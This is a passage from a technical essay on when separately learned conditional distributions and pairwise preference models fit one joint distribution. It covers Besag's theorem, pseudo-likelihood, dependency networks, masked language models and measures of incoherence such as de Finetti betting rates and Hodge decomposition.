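P(1,1,1)/P(0,0,0) = P(1,0,0)/P(0,0,0) × P(1,1,0)/P(1,0,0) × P(1,1,1)/P(1,1,0)

Each fraction on the right compares two versions that differ in one part, so we can calculate it from the conditional for that part. Once we know each version's probability relative to (0,0,0), we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Julian Besag used this expansion in 1974 to show that full conditionals determine the joint distribution uniquely if that distribution meets a positivity condition. Under this condition, as Yu (2010) puts it in *Markov Random Fields*, if the values "can occur singly they can occur together."

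Besag's result assumes that a joint distribution exists. If none does, the probability ratio depends on the order of the changes. In the incompatible example, an answer that is both helpful and accurate is 1 × 9 = 9 times as probable as one that is neither if we change helpfulness first, but only 1 × 4 = 4 times as probable if we change accuracy first. Ten parts can change in about 3.6 million orders, and compatible conditionals must give the same ratio for all of them.

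Besag was interested in spatial data, such as the spread of disease through a field of tomato plants (an example from his paper, reproduced in Green's *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010*, 2011). A plant's risk of infection depends mostly on the plants around it. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem describes the joint distributions that fit this kind of dependence. John Hammersley and Peter Clifford worked it out at Berkeley in 1971 but never published their paper, as Clifford recounts in *Markov Random Fields in Statistics*. Besag's 1974 paper gave a simpler proof.

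Suppose that every pattern of infection is possible and that each plant's risk, given all the others, depends only on its neighbours. By the theorem, the log-probability of a whole pattern is then a constant plus a sum of terms, each depending only on the plants in one clique. A clique is a single plant or a group of plants that are all neighbours of one another. Conversely, if each plant has finitely many possible states, any choice of clique terms gives a valid joint distribution in which each plant's risk, given all the others, depends only on its neighbours.

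Gill (2011), in *The Hammersley-Clifford theorem*, gives a short proof that shows where these terms come from. The term for a pair of plants is the logarithm of their odds ratio when all other plants are in a fixed reference state, such as healthy. If the two plants aren't neighbours, neither affects the other's risk once we know the state of the rest, so the odds ratio is 1 and the term is zero.

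The theorem allows compatible models much less freedom than separately trained models have. In a ten-by-ten field where each plant has up to four neighbours, the cliques are the 100 single plants and the 180 adjacent pairs, so 280 numbers fix the joint distribution. A separate model for each plant could give a different risk for every combination of sick and healthy neighbours, for a total of 1,296 numbers across the field. For the models to be compatible, infection in plant 1 must at least add as much to the log-odds of infection in plant 2 as infection in plant 2 adds to the log-odds of infection in plant 1, and the same must hold for every other pair of neighbours. The helpfulness and accuracy models fail this test, because one adds ln 4, or 1.39, and the other adds ln 9, or 2.20.

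Adding up 280 terms is easy, but the constant depends on a sum over all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of infection. *Marginal Pseudo-Likelihood Learning of Markov Network Structures* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2014) describes such sums as intractable for most networks beyond toy size, which is one reason for training on conditionals instead. The constant cancels when we compare two patterns, so we don't need it to search for the best background model z when learning the prior.

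### Conditionals as preference models

Take an object x and a version x′ that differs from it in one part. The conditional probability of the old part is P(x) divided by the probability of the rest, and that of the new part is P(x′) divided by the same number. The divisor cancels, which leaves:

log [P(new part given rest) / P(old part given rest)] = log P(x′) − log P(x)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log P as the score. A conditional is therefore a preference model limited to comparing objects that differ in one part. For example, the first model's 0.8 is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing "helpful and accurate" over "unhelpful and accurate".

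If the scores come from one joint distribution, any series of changes that ends where it began must have log-odds that add up to zero. The four probabilities in the original example fail this test:

| Change | Held fixed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful to helpful | Not accurate | 0 |
| Not accurate to accurate | Helpful | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| Helpful to unhelpful | Accurate | −ln 4 = −1.39 |
| Accurate to not accurate | Unhelpful | 0 |

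The loop sum is ln(9/4), or about 0.81.

Yao, Chen and Wang (2014), in *On compatibility of discrete full conditional distributions*, prove that this test is complete when each part has finitely many values. They draw a point for each possible combination of values and a line between two points whenever a conditional gives the ratio of their probabilities. The conditionals are compatible if and only if the ratios multiply to 1 around every loop, or equivalently, the log-odds add up to zero. To build the joint distribution, we give one point a score of 0 and score every other point by adding the log-odds along a path to it. Any two paths to the same point give the same score because together they form a loop. We then exponentiate the scores and divide each result by the sum of the results.

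The points in this argument can also be whole answers, with the log-odds from a pairwise preference model on the lines. One reward model can then reproduce all the preferences if and only if every loop sum is zero. For the earlier chain of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.6, the loop sum is 1 + 1 − 0.41, or 1.59. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) allows for nonzero loop sums by splitting the log-odds into score differences and a separate cyclic part.

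### Which loops need checking

Yao and colleagues describe a way to avoid checking every loop, which would take far too long. We choose just enough comparisons to connect all the points without forming a loop, calculate the scores from these, and check whether the remaining comparisons agree. For sixteen answers, we calculate the scores from fifteen comparisons and check them against the other 105.

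If a model has compared every pair, checking every triangle is enough to show consistency, because longer loops split into triangles. If some pairs are missing, checking triangles may not be enough. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives an example in which every triangle is consistent but the comparisons contain a cycle of length six.

For full conditionals with no impossible combinations, it is enough to check loops of four steps that change two parts and then change them back. Checking smaller groups was not enough for the loop of 101 statements because each claim there concerned only two statements and ignored the rest. A full conditional takes account of everything else in the object, which is why small loops are enough, but this also makes each question harder. A person judging one sentence of z would have to consider the whole library, which is the difficulty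 Shah saw in the last step of a debate.

Comparisons can contradict one another only if they form a loop. Reward models are trained mostly on isolated pairs, so their training data can't show whether the raters' judgements are coherent.

### Impossible combinations

Zero probabilities remove points from the graph, and small loops may disappear with them. One example in Yao and colleagues has two variables with three values each and only six possible combinations:

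| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| X = 2 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| X = 3 | Possible | Impossible | Possible |

Given Y, the first model treats the two possible values of X as equally likely. Given X, the second model makes the higher possible value of Y twice as likely as the lower. The odds-ratio test can't detect a conflict here, because every set of four cells that could form an odds ratio includes an impossible combination. But the six possible cells form a loop in which the ratios multiply to 2 instead of 1, so the models are incompatible. *On compatibility/incompatibility of two discrete probability distributions* (2019) warns more generally that the odds-ratio test can't guarantee a joint distribution when both conditionals have zeros in the same places.

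Zero probabilities can also leave the joint distribution undetermined. Suppose two sentences both mean that huskies look like wolves, so each is certainly true if the other is true and certainly false if the other is false. The only possible combinations are "both true" and "both false", and changing the truth value of just one sentence can't lead from one to the other. The conditionals then fit any probability that both are true, so we can't learn from them whether huskies look like wolves.

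Near-duplicates cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose a person gives the first of two near-duplicate sentences a probability of 0.009 if the second is false, and the second a probability of 0.999 if the first is true. Brook's expansion then makes "both true" about 9 times as probable as "both false". If the person had given 0.9999 instead of 0.999, "both true" would be about 91 times as probable. Few people can reliably tell 0.999 from 0.9999, and a large z would contain many near-duplicates.

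The Hammersley–Clifford theorem can also fail when some combinations are impossible. Yu gives a counterexample that Moussouris published in 1974, with four switches in a ring. Eight of the sixteen settings each have probability 1/8, and the others never occur. Given its two neighbours, each switch is independent of the one opposite, as the theorem requires. The setting 0010 never occurs, but each pair of neighbouring values in it occurs in some other setting. A product of clique terms, which here are terms for neighbouring pairs, therefore can't give 0010 a probability of zero without also ruling out a setting that does occur. The full conditionals still determine the joint distribution here, but it can't be written as a product of clique terms.

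### Preferences that aren't probabilities

We can turn any reward model's scores for a finite set of answers into a probability distribution by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. These probabilities don't measure how likely the answers are to be true. If one answer scores 2 points more than another for helpfulness, it gets about 7.4 times the probability, but it may well be less accurate.

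Asking people which of two background models is more plausible brings preferences closer to probabilities, but the scale can still be wrong. If people are too decisive and their log-odds are always twice what they should be, every loop sum is still zero, so the preferences pass the test. But in the compatible example, the distribution built from them would give "helpful and accurate" a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.57.

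People can also fail the test even when their underlying beliefs are coherent. Suppose a is 2 points above b in log-probability and b is 2 points above c, but people never choose any option more than 95% of the time, perhaps because they sometimes click the wrong button. The log-odds for a over c are then at most 2.94 instead of 4, and the loop sum is 1.06 instead of 0.

Groups of people can produce a nonzero loop sum without any errors. For the three raters whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08.

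## What does pseudo-likelihood guarantee when each part is fitted separately?

After the conditionals have been learned from data, loop sums can show whether they fit one joint distribution. Besag used conditionals because fitting them takes much less computation than fitting the joint distribution.

### The cost of the joint probability

Take three tomato plants in a row. Each infected plant adds −1 to a pattern's score, and each pair of infected neighbours adds 1, so the pattern with all three infected scores −3 + 2 = −1. To turn scores into probabilities, we exponentiate them and divide by their total over all patterns, the normalising constant Z:

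P(x) = exp(score of x) / Z

Here Z adds up eight terms and comes to 3.34, so all three plants are infected with probability 0.37/3.34, or 0.11.

Suppose we don't know the two numbers (−1 and 1) and want to estimate them from observed patterns. With maximum likelihood, we choose the numbers that make the observed patterns most probable. We can't leave out Z, because then we could improve the fit without limit by raising every score. But Z changes whenever the numbers change, so we have to recompute it at every step of the search. With 100 plants, that means adding up about 10³⁰ terms each time.

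Besag's alternative from 1975, as *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) describes it, replaces the joint likelihood with a product of full conditionals. For numbers θ, the pseudo-likelihood of the data is

PL(θ) = product over patterns and over plants j of P(xⱼ given all the other plants; θ)

When all three plants are infected, each end plant has one infected neighbour, so its log-odds of infection are −1 + 1 = 0 and its probability is 0.5. The middle plant has two infected neighbours, so its log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1 and its probability is 0.73. The pattern's pseudo-likelihood is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.18, compared with a joint probability of 0.11. The pseudo-likelihoods of all eight patterns add up to 1.11, so they aren't probabilities, and we use them only to compare values of θ. Pseudo-likelihood takes much less computation,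 because 100 plants need only 100 sums of two terms each.

Each full conditional works as a Bradley–Terry comparison between patterns that differ in one plant. Maximising pseudo-likelihood therefore amounts to training a reward model on comparisons in which the real data are always preferred to copies with one plant changed.

### What more data guarantees

The maximum pseudo-likelihood estimate is statistically consistent if the true distribution belongs to the family we are fitting and gives every pattern a positive probability, and if different values of θ give different distributions. This means that the estimate approaches the true θ as the number of independently drawn patterns grows.

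No prediction of one plant from the others has a higher average log-probability than the true conditional. The true θ gives the true conditional for every plant, so it maximises all the factors at once. Any other θ that did equally well would have the same full conditionals and so, by Besag's 1974 result, the same joint distribution.

The guarantee also requires the conditionals to share their numbers. The number for infected neighbours appears in the factors for both plant 1 and plant 2, so both must use the same estimate. This sharing makes the result coherent regardless of how much data there is, although more data make the estimates more accurate. Even with only ten patterns to fit, the estimated numbers define one score for each possible pattern, so every loop sum is zero.

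Pseudo-likelihood can be less precise than maximum likelihood. In the three-plant example, suppose we know that each infected plant adds −1 and want to estimate only the number for neighbours. With a large sample, pseudo-likelihood then needs about 1.3 times as many patterns as maximum likelihood to be equally precise. For two variables whose joint table can take any form, the two methods are equally precise because both return the observed frequencies.

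Pseudo-likelihood can outperform maximum likelihood in practice. Lee (2015), in *Selective Inference and Learning Mixed Graphical Models*, compared the two methods on models that mix continuous and categorical variables. Pseudo-likelihood did better in all the experiments, even when he measured the fit by the likelihood itself. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees maximum likelihood an advantage only when the model is correct and the sample is large.

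### When the model is wrong

If no θ gives the true distribution, the two methods can settle on different answers even with unlimited data. Maximum likelihood chooses the distribution q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p, which is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over draws from p. Takabatake and Akaho define a matching quantity for pseudo-likelihood, the full conditional divergence:

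FC(p, q) = average over parts i, and over draws from p, of log p(xᵢ given the rest) − log q(xᵢ given the rest)

They show that maximising pseudo-likelihood is the same as minimising this quantity, and that it is never larger than the KL divergence. It can be much smaller, as two near-duplicate sentences about huskies show:

| | Both true | Both false | Only the first true | Only the second true | KL divergence | FC divergence |
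|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.899 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.369 | 0.001 |
| Model B | 0.890 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Each sentence is true with probability 0.9. Model B gets this probability right but slightly underestimates how closely the sentences are linked. Model A gets the link nearly right but gives each sentence probability 0.5. Between the two, maximum likelihood would select B and pseudo-likelihood would select A. A is the wrong choice for learning the prior, because p(z) is meant to represent how plausible the sentences are.

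### Learning each conditional alone

Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization*, removed the shared parameters. Their dependency network has one conditional distribution per variable, and they fitted a separate model for each. They used decision trees, but any classification method would work. Hofmann and Tresp, in *Nonlinear Markov Networks for Continuous Variables*, had already used neural networks to model the conditional distributions.

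One of the main applications was predicting preferences. *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (2000), a shorter paper on the same work, used records of which of 203 television programmes people had watched. For each programme, a model estimated the probability that someone would watch it given everything else they had watched. Recommendations need only these conditionals, whether or not a joint distribution exists. On this dataset and two sets of website visits, dependency networks were almost as accurate as Bayesian networks, which always define a joint distribution, and needed less computation.

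Conditionals learned separately can still be compatible. If the helpfulness and accuracy models each recorded frequencies in the same set of labelled answers, both would be conditionals of one table of counts and would fit together exactly. They become incompatible if they learn from different answers or simplify the data differently. For example, the decision tree for one variable may drop an influence that looks too weak to matter, while the tree for the other variable keeps it. Heckerman and colleagues therefore expect conditionals learned in this way to be incompatible, except in the extreme case where the true distribution is among the possible models, the search finds it, and the data are practically unlimited.

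Lee's comparisons suggest that sharing parameters between the conditionals helps most when data are scarce. With 100 examples and little regularization, fitting all the conditionals together seemed to overfit less than fitting separate regressions, but the two methods performed very similarly with 10,000 examples.

### Agreeing on who the neighbours are

Separate models can also differ in which variables they connect. Suppose the model for plant 1 includes plant 2, but the model for plant 2 leaves out plant 1. The two can't be compatible, because infection in plant 2 then adds to the log-odds of infection in plant 1, but not the other way around.

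Two common repairs are the "and" rule, which keeps a link only if both models use it, and the "or" rule, which keeps it if either does. Pensar and colleagues find neither quite satisfactory, so they use the "or" rule to collect candidate links and then search among them for the symmetric network with the best overall score.

Pensar and colleagues score networks by the marginal pseudo-likelihood, which averages the pseudo-likelihood over possible values of the conditional probabilities, weighted by a prior. A network with more links has more probabilities to average over, and most of their possible values fit the data badly, so the score penalises unnecessary links without a separate setting. To simplify computation, the prior treats the conditional distributions as independent of one another, although Pensar and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the relations a joint distribution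 imposes. They still prove that the score selects the true set of links as the amount of data grows, if the data come from a network of the assumed kind.

The same loss of precision appears in their tests. On a network of six variables, a score based on the exact likelihood found the true network more often than marginal pseudo-likelihood at every sample size they tried. The exact score also had a clear advantage on a star-shaped network, in which one variable is linked to all the others. Marginal pseudo-likelihood missed more true links but added fewer false ones. The exact score is only practical for networks with a special structure, however. On a network without that structure, marginal pseudo-likelihood clearly did better, even though the exact score got credit for any network that contained all the true links.

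A symmetric set of links still doesn't make the conditionals compatible. The helpfulness model has a link to accuracy and the accuracy model has a link to helpfulness, but their multipliers still differ, at 4 and 9. According to Pensar and colleagues, the method in Höfling and Tibshirani (2009), *Estimation of Sparse Binary Pairwise Markov Networks using Pseudo-likelihoods*, also keeps the strengths of the links compatible throughout the fitting.

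### Sampling from conditionals that don't fit

Gibbs sampling can still produce a joint distribution from a dependency network when the conditionals are incompatible. Heckerman and colleagues call this pseudo-Gibbs sampling. In the section *Definition and Basic Properties* of their 2000 paper, they prove that if the variables are drawn in a fixed order, the process settles into the same distribution from any starting point. The proof requires that each variable has finitely many values and that no conditional probability is zero, but it doesn't require the conditionals to be compatible.

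We can derive the earlier shares of 66.5% and 63.6% for the helpfulness and accuracy models. Let p be the long-run share of helpful answers and q the share of accurate ones. The accuracy model gives helpful answers a 0.9 probability of being accurate and other answers 0.5, so q = 0.5 + 0.4p. Similarly, the helpfulness model gives p = 0.5 + 0.3q. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.739 and q = 0.795. Multiplying p and q by the conditionals gives the first two columns of the table. The last column shows the result of tossing a coin before each draw to decide which variable to redraw.

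| | Just after drawing accuracy | Just after drawing helpfulness | Random choice of variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and accurate | 0.665 | 0.636 | 0.651 |
| Helpful, not accurate | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| Accurate, not helpful | 0.131 | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| Neither | 0.131 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 4 | 5.9 |

When we alternate between drawing accuracy and helpfulness, the table exactly matches the model we used for the latest draw and contradicts the other. If we instead choose at random which variable to draw, the table matches neither model.

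Takabatake and Akaho explain this geometrically. The distributions that agree with a given model form a surface, and each draw moves the current distribution to the closest point, by KL divergence, on the surface for the model just used. The surfaces for the helpfulness and accuracy models don't meet, so the process keeps alternating between the first two distributions in the table.

### Do small errors stay small?

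Heckerman and colleagues argue that conditionals learned from the same data should nearly fit together, so sampling the variables in different orders should give similar results. This assumes that sampling doesn't magnify small errors. In support, they report a 2000 result by Reimar Hofmann that if the learned conditionals differ only slightly from the true ones, the joint distribution also differs only slightly from the true one. His result applies to discrete variables with positive conditionals, with differences measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences.

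How small the errors must be depends on the conditionals. In the husky example, the correct probability of each sentence is 0.999 if the other is true and 0.010 if the other is false. Model A gives 0.998 and 0.002. No conditional is off by more than 0.008, but sampling from Model A's conditionals gives each sentence a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Hofmann's result still holds, because much smaller errors would have a small effect.

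The 2000 paper's section *Near Consistency* applies a general bound on such errors. The bound is half the size of the error in the sampling steps, multiplied by the longest average time the process takes to get from one state to another. For a data set with six variables, it was ½ × 0.84 × 40 = 16.8, which allowed a probability to be wrong by almost 17 times its true value. The actual error was far smaller. The bound still shows that errors do less harm when the process moves quickly between states. With the husky sentences it moves slowly, since when both are true, only about one draw in 900 makes one of them false.

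Lin, Liu and Smith (2025), in *Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Graphical Models*, explain that errors are generally safe only if they are much smaller than the rate at which the process converges, but show that in many cases errors up to roughly the square root of that rate are acceptable. For the husky sentences, the rate is about 0.01 per draw and its square root is 0.1, yet an error of 0.008 caused the damage, so the square-root limit evidently does not hold for near-duplicates.

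Takabatake and Akaho's bound is much tighter, but it limits a different kind of error. It applies when we pick at random which variable to redraw. Let π be the distribution that sampling settles into and p any distribution to compare it with. Then FC(p, π) is at most the average KL divergence of the learned conditionals from those of p. So if the learned conditionals are accurate on average, the conditionals of the sampled distribution are accurate too.

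Suppose the first model is exactly right, but the probability that a helpful answer is accurate should be 0.8 instead of 0.9. The true table is then the compatible one, in which 57% of answers are both helpful and accurate, while sampling gives 65%. The actual divergence is 0.012, and the bound is 0.016. Takabatake and Akaho also tested the bound on four data sets with twelve binary variables each, and the divergence was between 75% and 100% of the bound.

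The sampled distribution provably approaches the true one as the data grow, provided that every combination has a positive probability, each model can use all the other variables if it needs to, and any penalty for complexity fades with more data. Separate learning can therefore be statistically consistent as well, but unlike learning with shared parameters, it guarantees coherence only in the limit of infinite data.

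With finite data, a small full conditional divergence may be a poor guide to the joint probabilities. If the learned conditionals came from model A, the bound would be only 0.001, but sampling would still change a probability of 0.9 to 0.5.

### Masked language models

Masked language models apply the same idea to text. Their developers train a network to predict hidden words in a sentence from the remaining words. If they hide one word at a time, the training objective is the log pseudo-likelihood, with words in place of plants. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a well-known example, although its developers hid about 15% of the words at once.

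The conditionals all come from one network and share its weights, but this doesn't meet the guarantee's requirement because the weights don't define one score for the whole sentence. The network computes each prediction in a separate run with a different word hidden, and nothing forces the results to agree.

Four queries are enough for an odds-ratio test on the sentence "They served ___ ___", where the first blank is "hot" or "iced" and the second is "tea" or "coffee". If changing "iced" to "hot" multiplies the odds of "tea" over "coffee" by 6, but changing "coffee" to "tea" multiplies the odds of "hot" over "iced" by 3, the loop sum is ln 2, or about 0.69. No distribution over sentences then fits all four answers.

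Hiding several words at once adds further constraints. When both words of "hot tea" are hidden, the network gives a probability for each word. The probability of the whole phrase should be the same whether we fill in "hot" first and then predict "tea", or the reverse. The network can get all these predictions nearly right and still give the phrase a different probability in each order.

Developers could guarantee coherence by training a network to score whole sentences and deriving each prediction from those scores. But filling one blank from a vocabulary of 30,000 words would then require scoring 30,000 sentences, while a masked language model gives all 30,000 probabilities in a single run.

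### From conditionals to preference models

A reward model resembles Besag's method because it uses a single scoring function for every comparison. Its preferences are coherent at any sample size, and it can be statistically consistent if the Bradley–Terry assumption is true. If the assumption is false, more data won't correct the resulting error. For example, no scoring function can reproduce the majority preferences of the three raters, because those preferences form a cycle.

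Separate preference models are closer to a dependency network, but there is less reason to expect their answers to fit together. Heckerman and colleagues relied on conditionals learned from the same data, whereas preference models may learn from different raters, prompts or instructions. If those sources disagree, collecting more data from each would make the models match their own sources more closely, without removing the disagreement. Even with the same data, each model must be flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, and those probabilities must fit together.

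Sampling can hide incoherent preferences. Suppose we start with one of three answers, pick another at random, and switch to it with the probability that the preference model assigns to it over the current one. If one set of scores explains the preferences, each answer's long-run share is proportional to its exponentiated score. With the earlier incoherent preferences of 0.73 for a over b, 0.73 for b over c and 0.6 for a over c, the process still settles, with shares of 0.50 for a, 0.29 for b and 0.21 for c. These shares look like an ordinary distribution, but they imply probabilities of 0.64, 0.58 and 0.71 for the same three comparisons, none of which matches the model's own. If a judge returns only verdicts, its probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the theorem that guarantees a unique distribution doesn't apply, because it requires positive probabilities.

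Incoherence matters more when developers need several related answers. Takabatake and Akaho point out that when we fix some variables and sample the rest, each choice of fixed values produces its own distribution, and these distributions may not all come from a single joint distribution. They consider this harmless when only one query is of interest. But developers use preference models for thousands of related comparisons, and the search for a background model z compares many candidates.

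The guarantees also concern average error over typical data. Takabatake and Akaho warn that estimates for rare conditions may be inaccurate, because rare cases carry little weight in the average. A language model trained to earn high ratings can move towards answers that were rare in the training data, and a low average error does little to ensure that those answers are rated accurately.

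## How is incoherence measured?

A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.41 is incoherent, and so is one that gives 0.9 to both. The second is clearly worse, but no joint distribution fits either model's answers, so checking whether one exists doesn't distinguish them. To compare models, we need to measure how far their answers are from fitting together. The available measures sometimes disagree about which of two models is worse, partly because some test whether the answers fit a probability distribution and others test whether they fit a score function.

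### Guaranteed loss

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as prices for bets. If a model gives claim A a probability of 0.6, 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. Suppose the model also gives not-A a probability of 0.5. A bettor who trusts these prices buys both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the bettor loses 0.10 whatever happens.

De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no finite combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. If one joint distribution produced all the prices, each bet has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every case. Conversely, for a finite list of claims, if no joint distribution can produce the prices, some combination of bets guarantees a loss.

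The size of the loss isn't yet a measure of incoherence, because buying twice as many tickets doubles it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets and take the highest ratio that an opponent can force. They define the size of one bet in three ways, and the size of a combination as either the total or the largest of the single sizes. For prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the six resulting rates are:

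| Size of one bet | Total size of the bets | Largest bet only |
|---|---|---|
| The most the bettor could lose on it | 0.10/1.10 = 0.091 | 0.10/0.60 = 0.167 |
| The most the opponent could lose on it | 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 | 0.10/0.50 = 0.200 |
| The number of tickets | 0.10/2 = 0.050 | 0.10/1 = 0.100 |

The choice matters most for claims that can't be true. Suppose a model gives "this husky is a dog and is not a dog" a probability of 0.01. The bettor is certain to lose the 0.01 paid for the ticket, which is the most they could lose, so the first rate is 1. It would still be 1 if the probability were 0.5. The opponent can't lose anything, so the second rate is infinite. Counting tickets gives more sensible values of 0.01 and 0.5, although Schervish and colleagues had found no betting interpretation of that measure. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they propose using such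 rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, where someone may not yet have worked out that a claim is impossible.

An opponent can also leave out answers that would dilute the result. In one of the 2002 examples, exactly one of three claims must be true, and their prices are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. Selling all three tickets guarantees a gain of 0.6, or 0.20 per ticket. Selling only the last two guarantees 0.5, or 0.25 per ticket, so the rate is 0.25. A rate based on the total size of the bets therefore reflects the worst group of answers. A hundred unrelated contradictions like the one between 0.6 and 0.5 still give 0.05 per ticket, the same as one. If we divide by the largest bet instead, the rate rises from 0.1 for one contradiction to 10 for a hundred.

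The method also works for choices without stated probabilities. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician who tests the same hypothesis in two experiments, one noisier than the other, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it in both. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this policy is best in the less noisy experiment only if the hypothesis has a probability of 0.76, and in the noisier one only if it has a probability of 0.67. An opponent can exploit this difference at a rate of up to 0.083, relative to the most the statistician could lose.

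For preferences, we can sell tickets on whether a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. In the cycle of three 0.70 preferences from the vectors at 120 degrees, the tickets cost 2.11 and pay at most 2, because no ranking satisfies all three preferences, so the buyer is guaranteed to lose at least 0.11. For the three raters whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the tickets cost exactly 2, so the buyer isn't guaranteed to lose. This measure therefore tests whether a probability distribution over rankings could produce the model's preferences, and it doesn't penalise a model for correctly predicting a divided group.

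### Distance to the nearest coherent answers

We can also measure how far the answers would have to move to become coherent. With squared distance, we look for the coherent probabilities q that are closest to the model's probabilities p:

Distance = smallest possible total of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

For 0.6 and 0.5, the closest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Each answer moves by 0.05, so the squared distance is 0.005. De Finetti also defined coherence using squared error, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that this led him to the same concept as his definition based on betting.

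Relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, gives a different distance. A probability of 0.5 for not-A amounts to 0.5 for A, so the model has given two estimates of A, 0.6 and 0.5. We look for the compromise with the smallest total KL divergence from the compromise to the two estimates. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a formula for this total, which for two equally trusted estimates is:

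−2 ln(√(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.4 × 0.5)) = 0.010

The best compromise is again 0.55, but the two methods can differ widely when one estimate is extreme. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and not-A 0.5, minimizing squared distance gives A a probability of 0.745, the average of 0.99 and 0.5. Minimizing relative entropy gives 0.909, because it averages the log-odds. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the estimates to the compromise, gives 0.745 again.

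Neither distance is right for every purpose. Squared distance treats a move from 0.99 to 0.98 like one from 0.51 to 0.50, although the first halves the odds. KL divergence becomes infinite if one estimate is 0 and the other is 1, so it can't compare judges that return only verdicts. Both can also be tiny even when small probabilities differ by a large factor. If one wording of a claim gets a probability of 0.001 and another gets 0.00001, the squared distance is about 0.0000005 and the total KL divergence is 0.0008. But log p(z) differs by 4.6, enough that it could change which background model scores higher.

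### Giving each source a weight

A model's answers may include marginal and conditional probabilities, and some may deserve more trust than others. Richardson and Halpern (2020), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, represent each variable as a point and each probability estimate as an arrow, with a weight β for how reliable it is. An arrow from X to Y carries the probabilities of Y given X. The inconsistency of the whole graph is the lowest value, over all joint distributions μ, of:

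Sum over arrows of β × average over x drawn from μ of D(μ(Y given x), p(Y given x))

Here p is the estimate on the arrow and D is the KL divergence from μ to p. The score is zero if some joint distribution matches every estimate.

In Richardson and Halpern's example, a visitor gives probability 0.95 to guns being illegal and 0.1 to something called a floomp being illegal. She then comes to believe that "floomp" probably means gun, so she gives probability 0.92 to the two having the same legal status. The last two estimates imply that the probability of guns being illegal is only 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164. With equal weights, the inconsistency is 1.02, and the best-fitting distribution gives probability 0.66 to guns being illegal. Richardson and Halpern point out that compromising immediately may be a mistake. If we keep all the estimates and notice the conflict, we can look up the law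 instead.

The conflict between the helpfulness and accuracy models is much smaller. With equal weights, the score is 0.006, and the best-fitting table has an odds ratio of 6, the geometric mean of 4 and 9. Giving the helpfulness model three times the weight of the accuracy model lowers the odds ratio to 4.9.

Richardson shows that many standard training penalties are scores of this kind. For example, the penalty for a comparison is the inconsistency between the model's probabilities and complete certainty about the person's choice. To measure coherence alone, we therefore have to leave the human labels out of the graph, because including them makes the score measure accuracy too.

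Adding an arrow or raising a weight can never lower the score, so a model may score worse simply because we asked it more questions. The score can also miss a direct contradiction. Suppose two models both assign probability 0.8 to an accurate answer being helpful, but for an inaccurate answer one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1. If no arrow fixes the share of inaccurate answers, a distribution in which every answer is accurate fits both models perfectly, so the score is zero. If we are certain that 40% of answers are inaccurate, the score rises to 0.41.

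The score is also hard to compute. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even closely approximating a version of it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

### The cyclic share of preferences

For preferences between pairs, we can measure how much of the pattern a score function fails to explain. Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye do this in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* by choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the observed preferences. If Y is the preference for i over j and w is the number of comparisons behind it, they minimise the total of:

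w × (r(i) − r(j) − Y)²

Suppose a model's log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c, and −1 for c over a. If every pair has been compared and counts equally, the best score for an answer is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of answers. Here a gets (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, b gets 0 and c gets −2/3.

| | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
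| b over c | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| c over a | −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum around the loop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 3 | 8/3 | 1/3 |

The remainder is purely cyclic, because it favours each answer over the next by the same amount. The squares in the last two columns add up to the total, so one ninth of the squared size of the preferences is cyclic. The ranking a-b-c fits all three preferences, so this measure detects incoherence that a search for cycles would miss.

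With more answers, the Hodge decomposition also splits the remainder into a part that comes from triangles and a part, called harmonic, that comes only from longer loops. The harmonic part is zero if every pair has been compared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the remainder comes from triangles, the order of close neighbours is unreliable but the order of distant items can be trusted. For example, we might doubt the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items but not that of the 4th, 60th and 100th.

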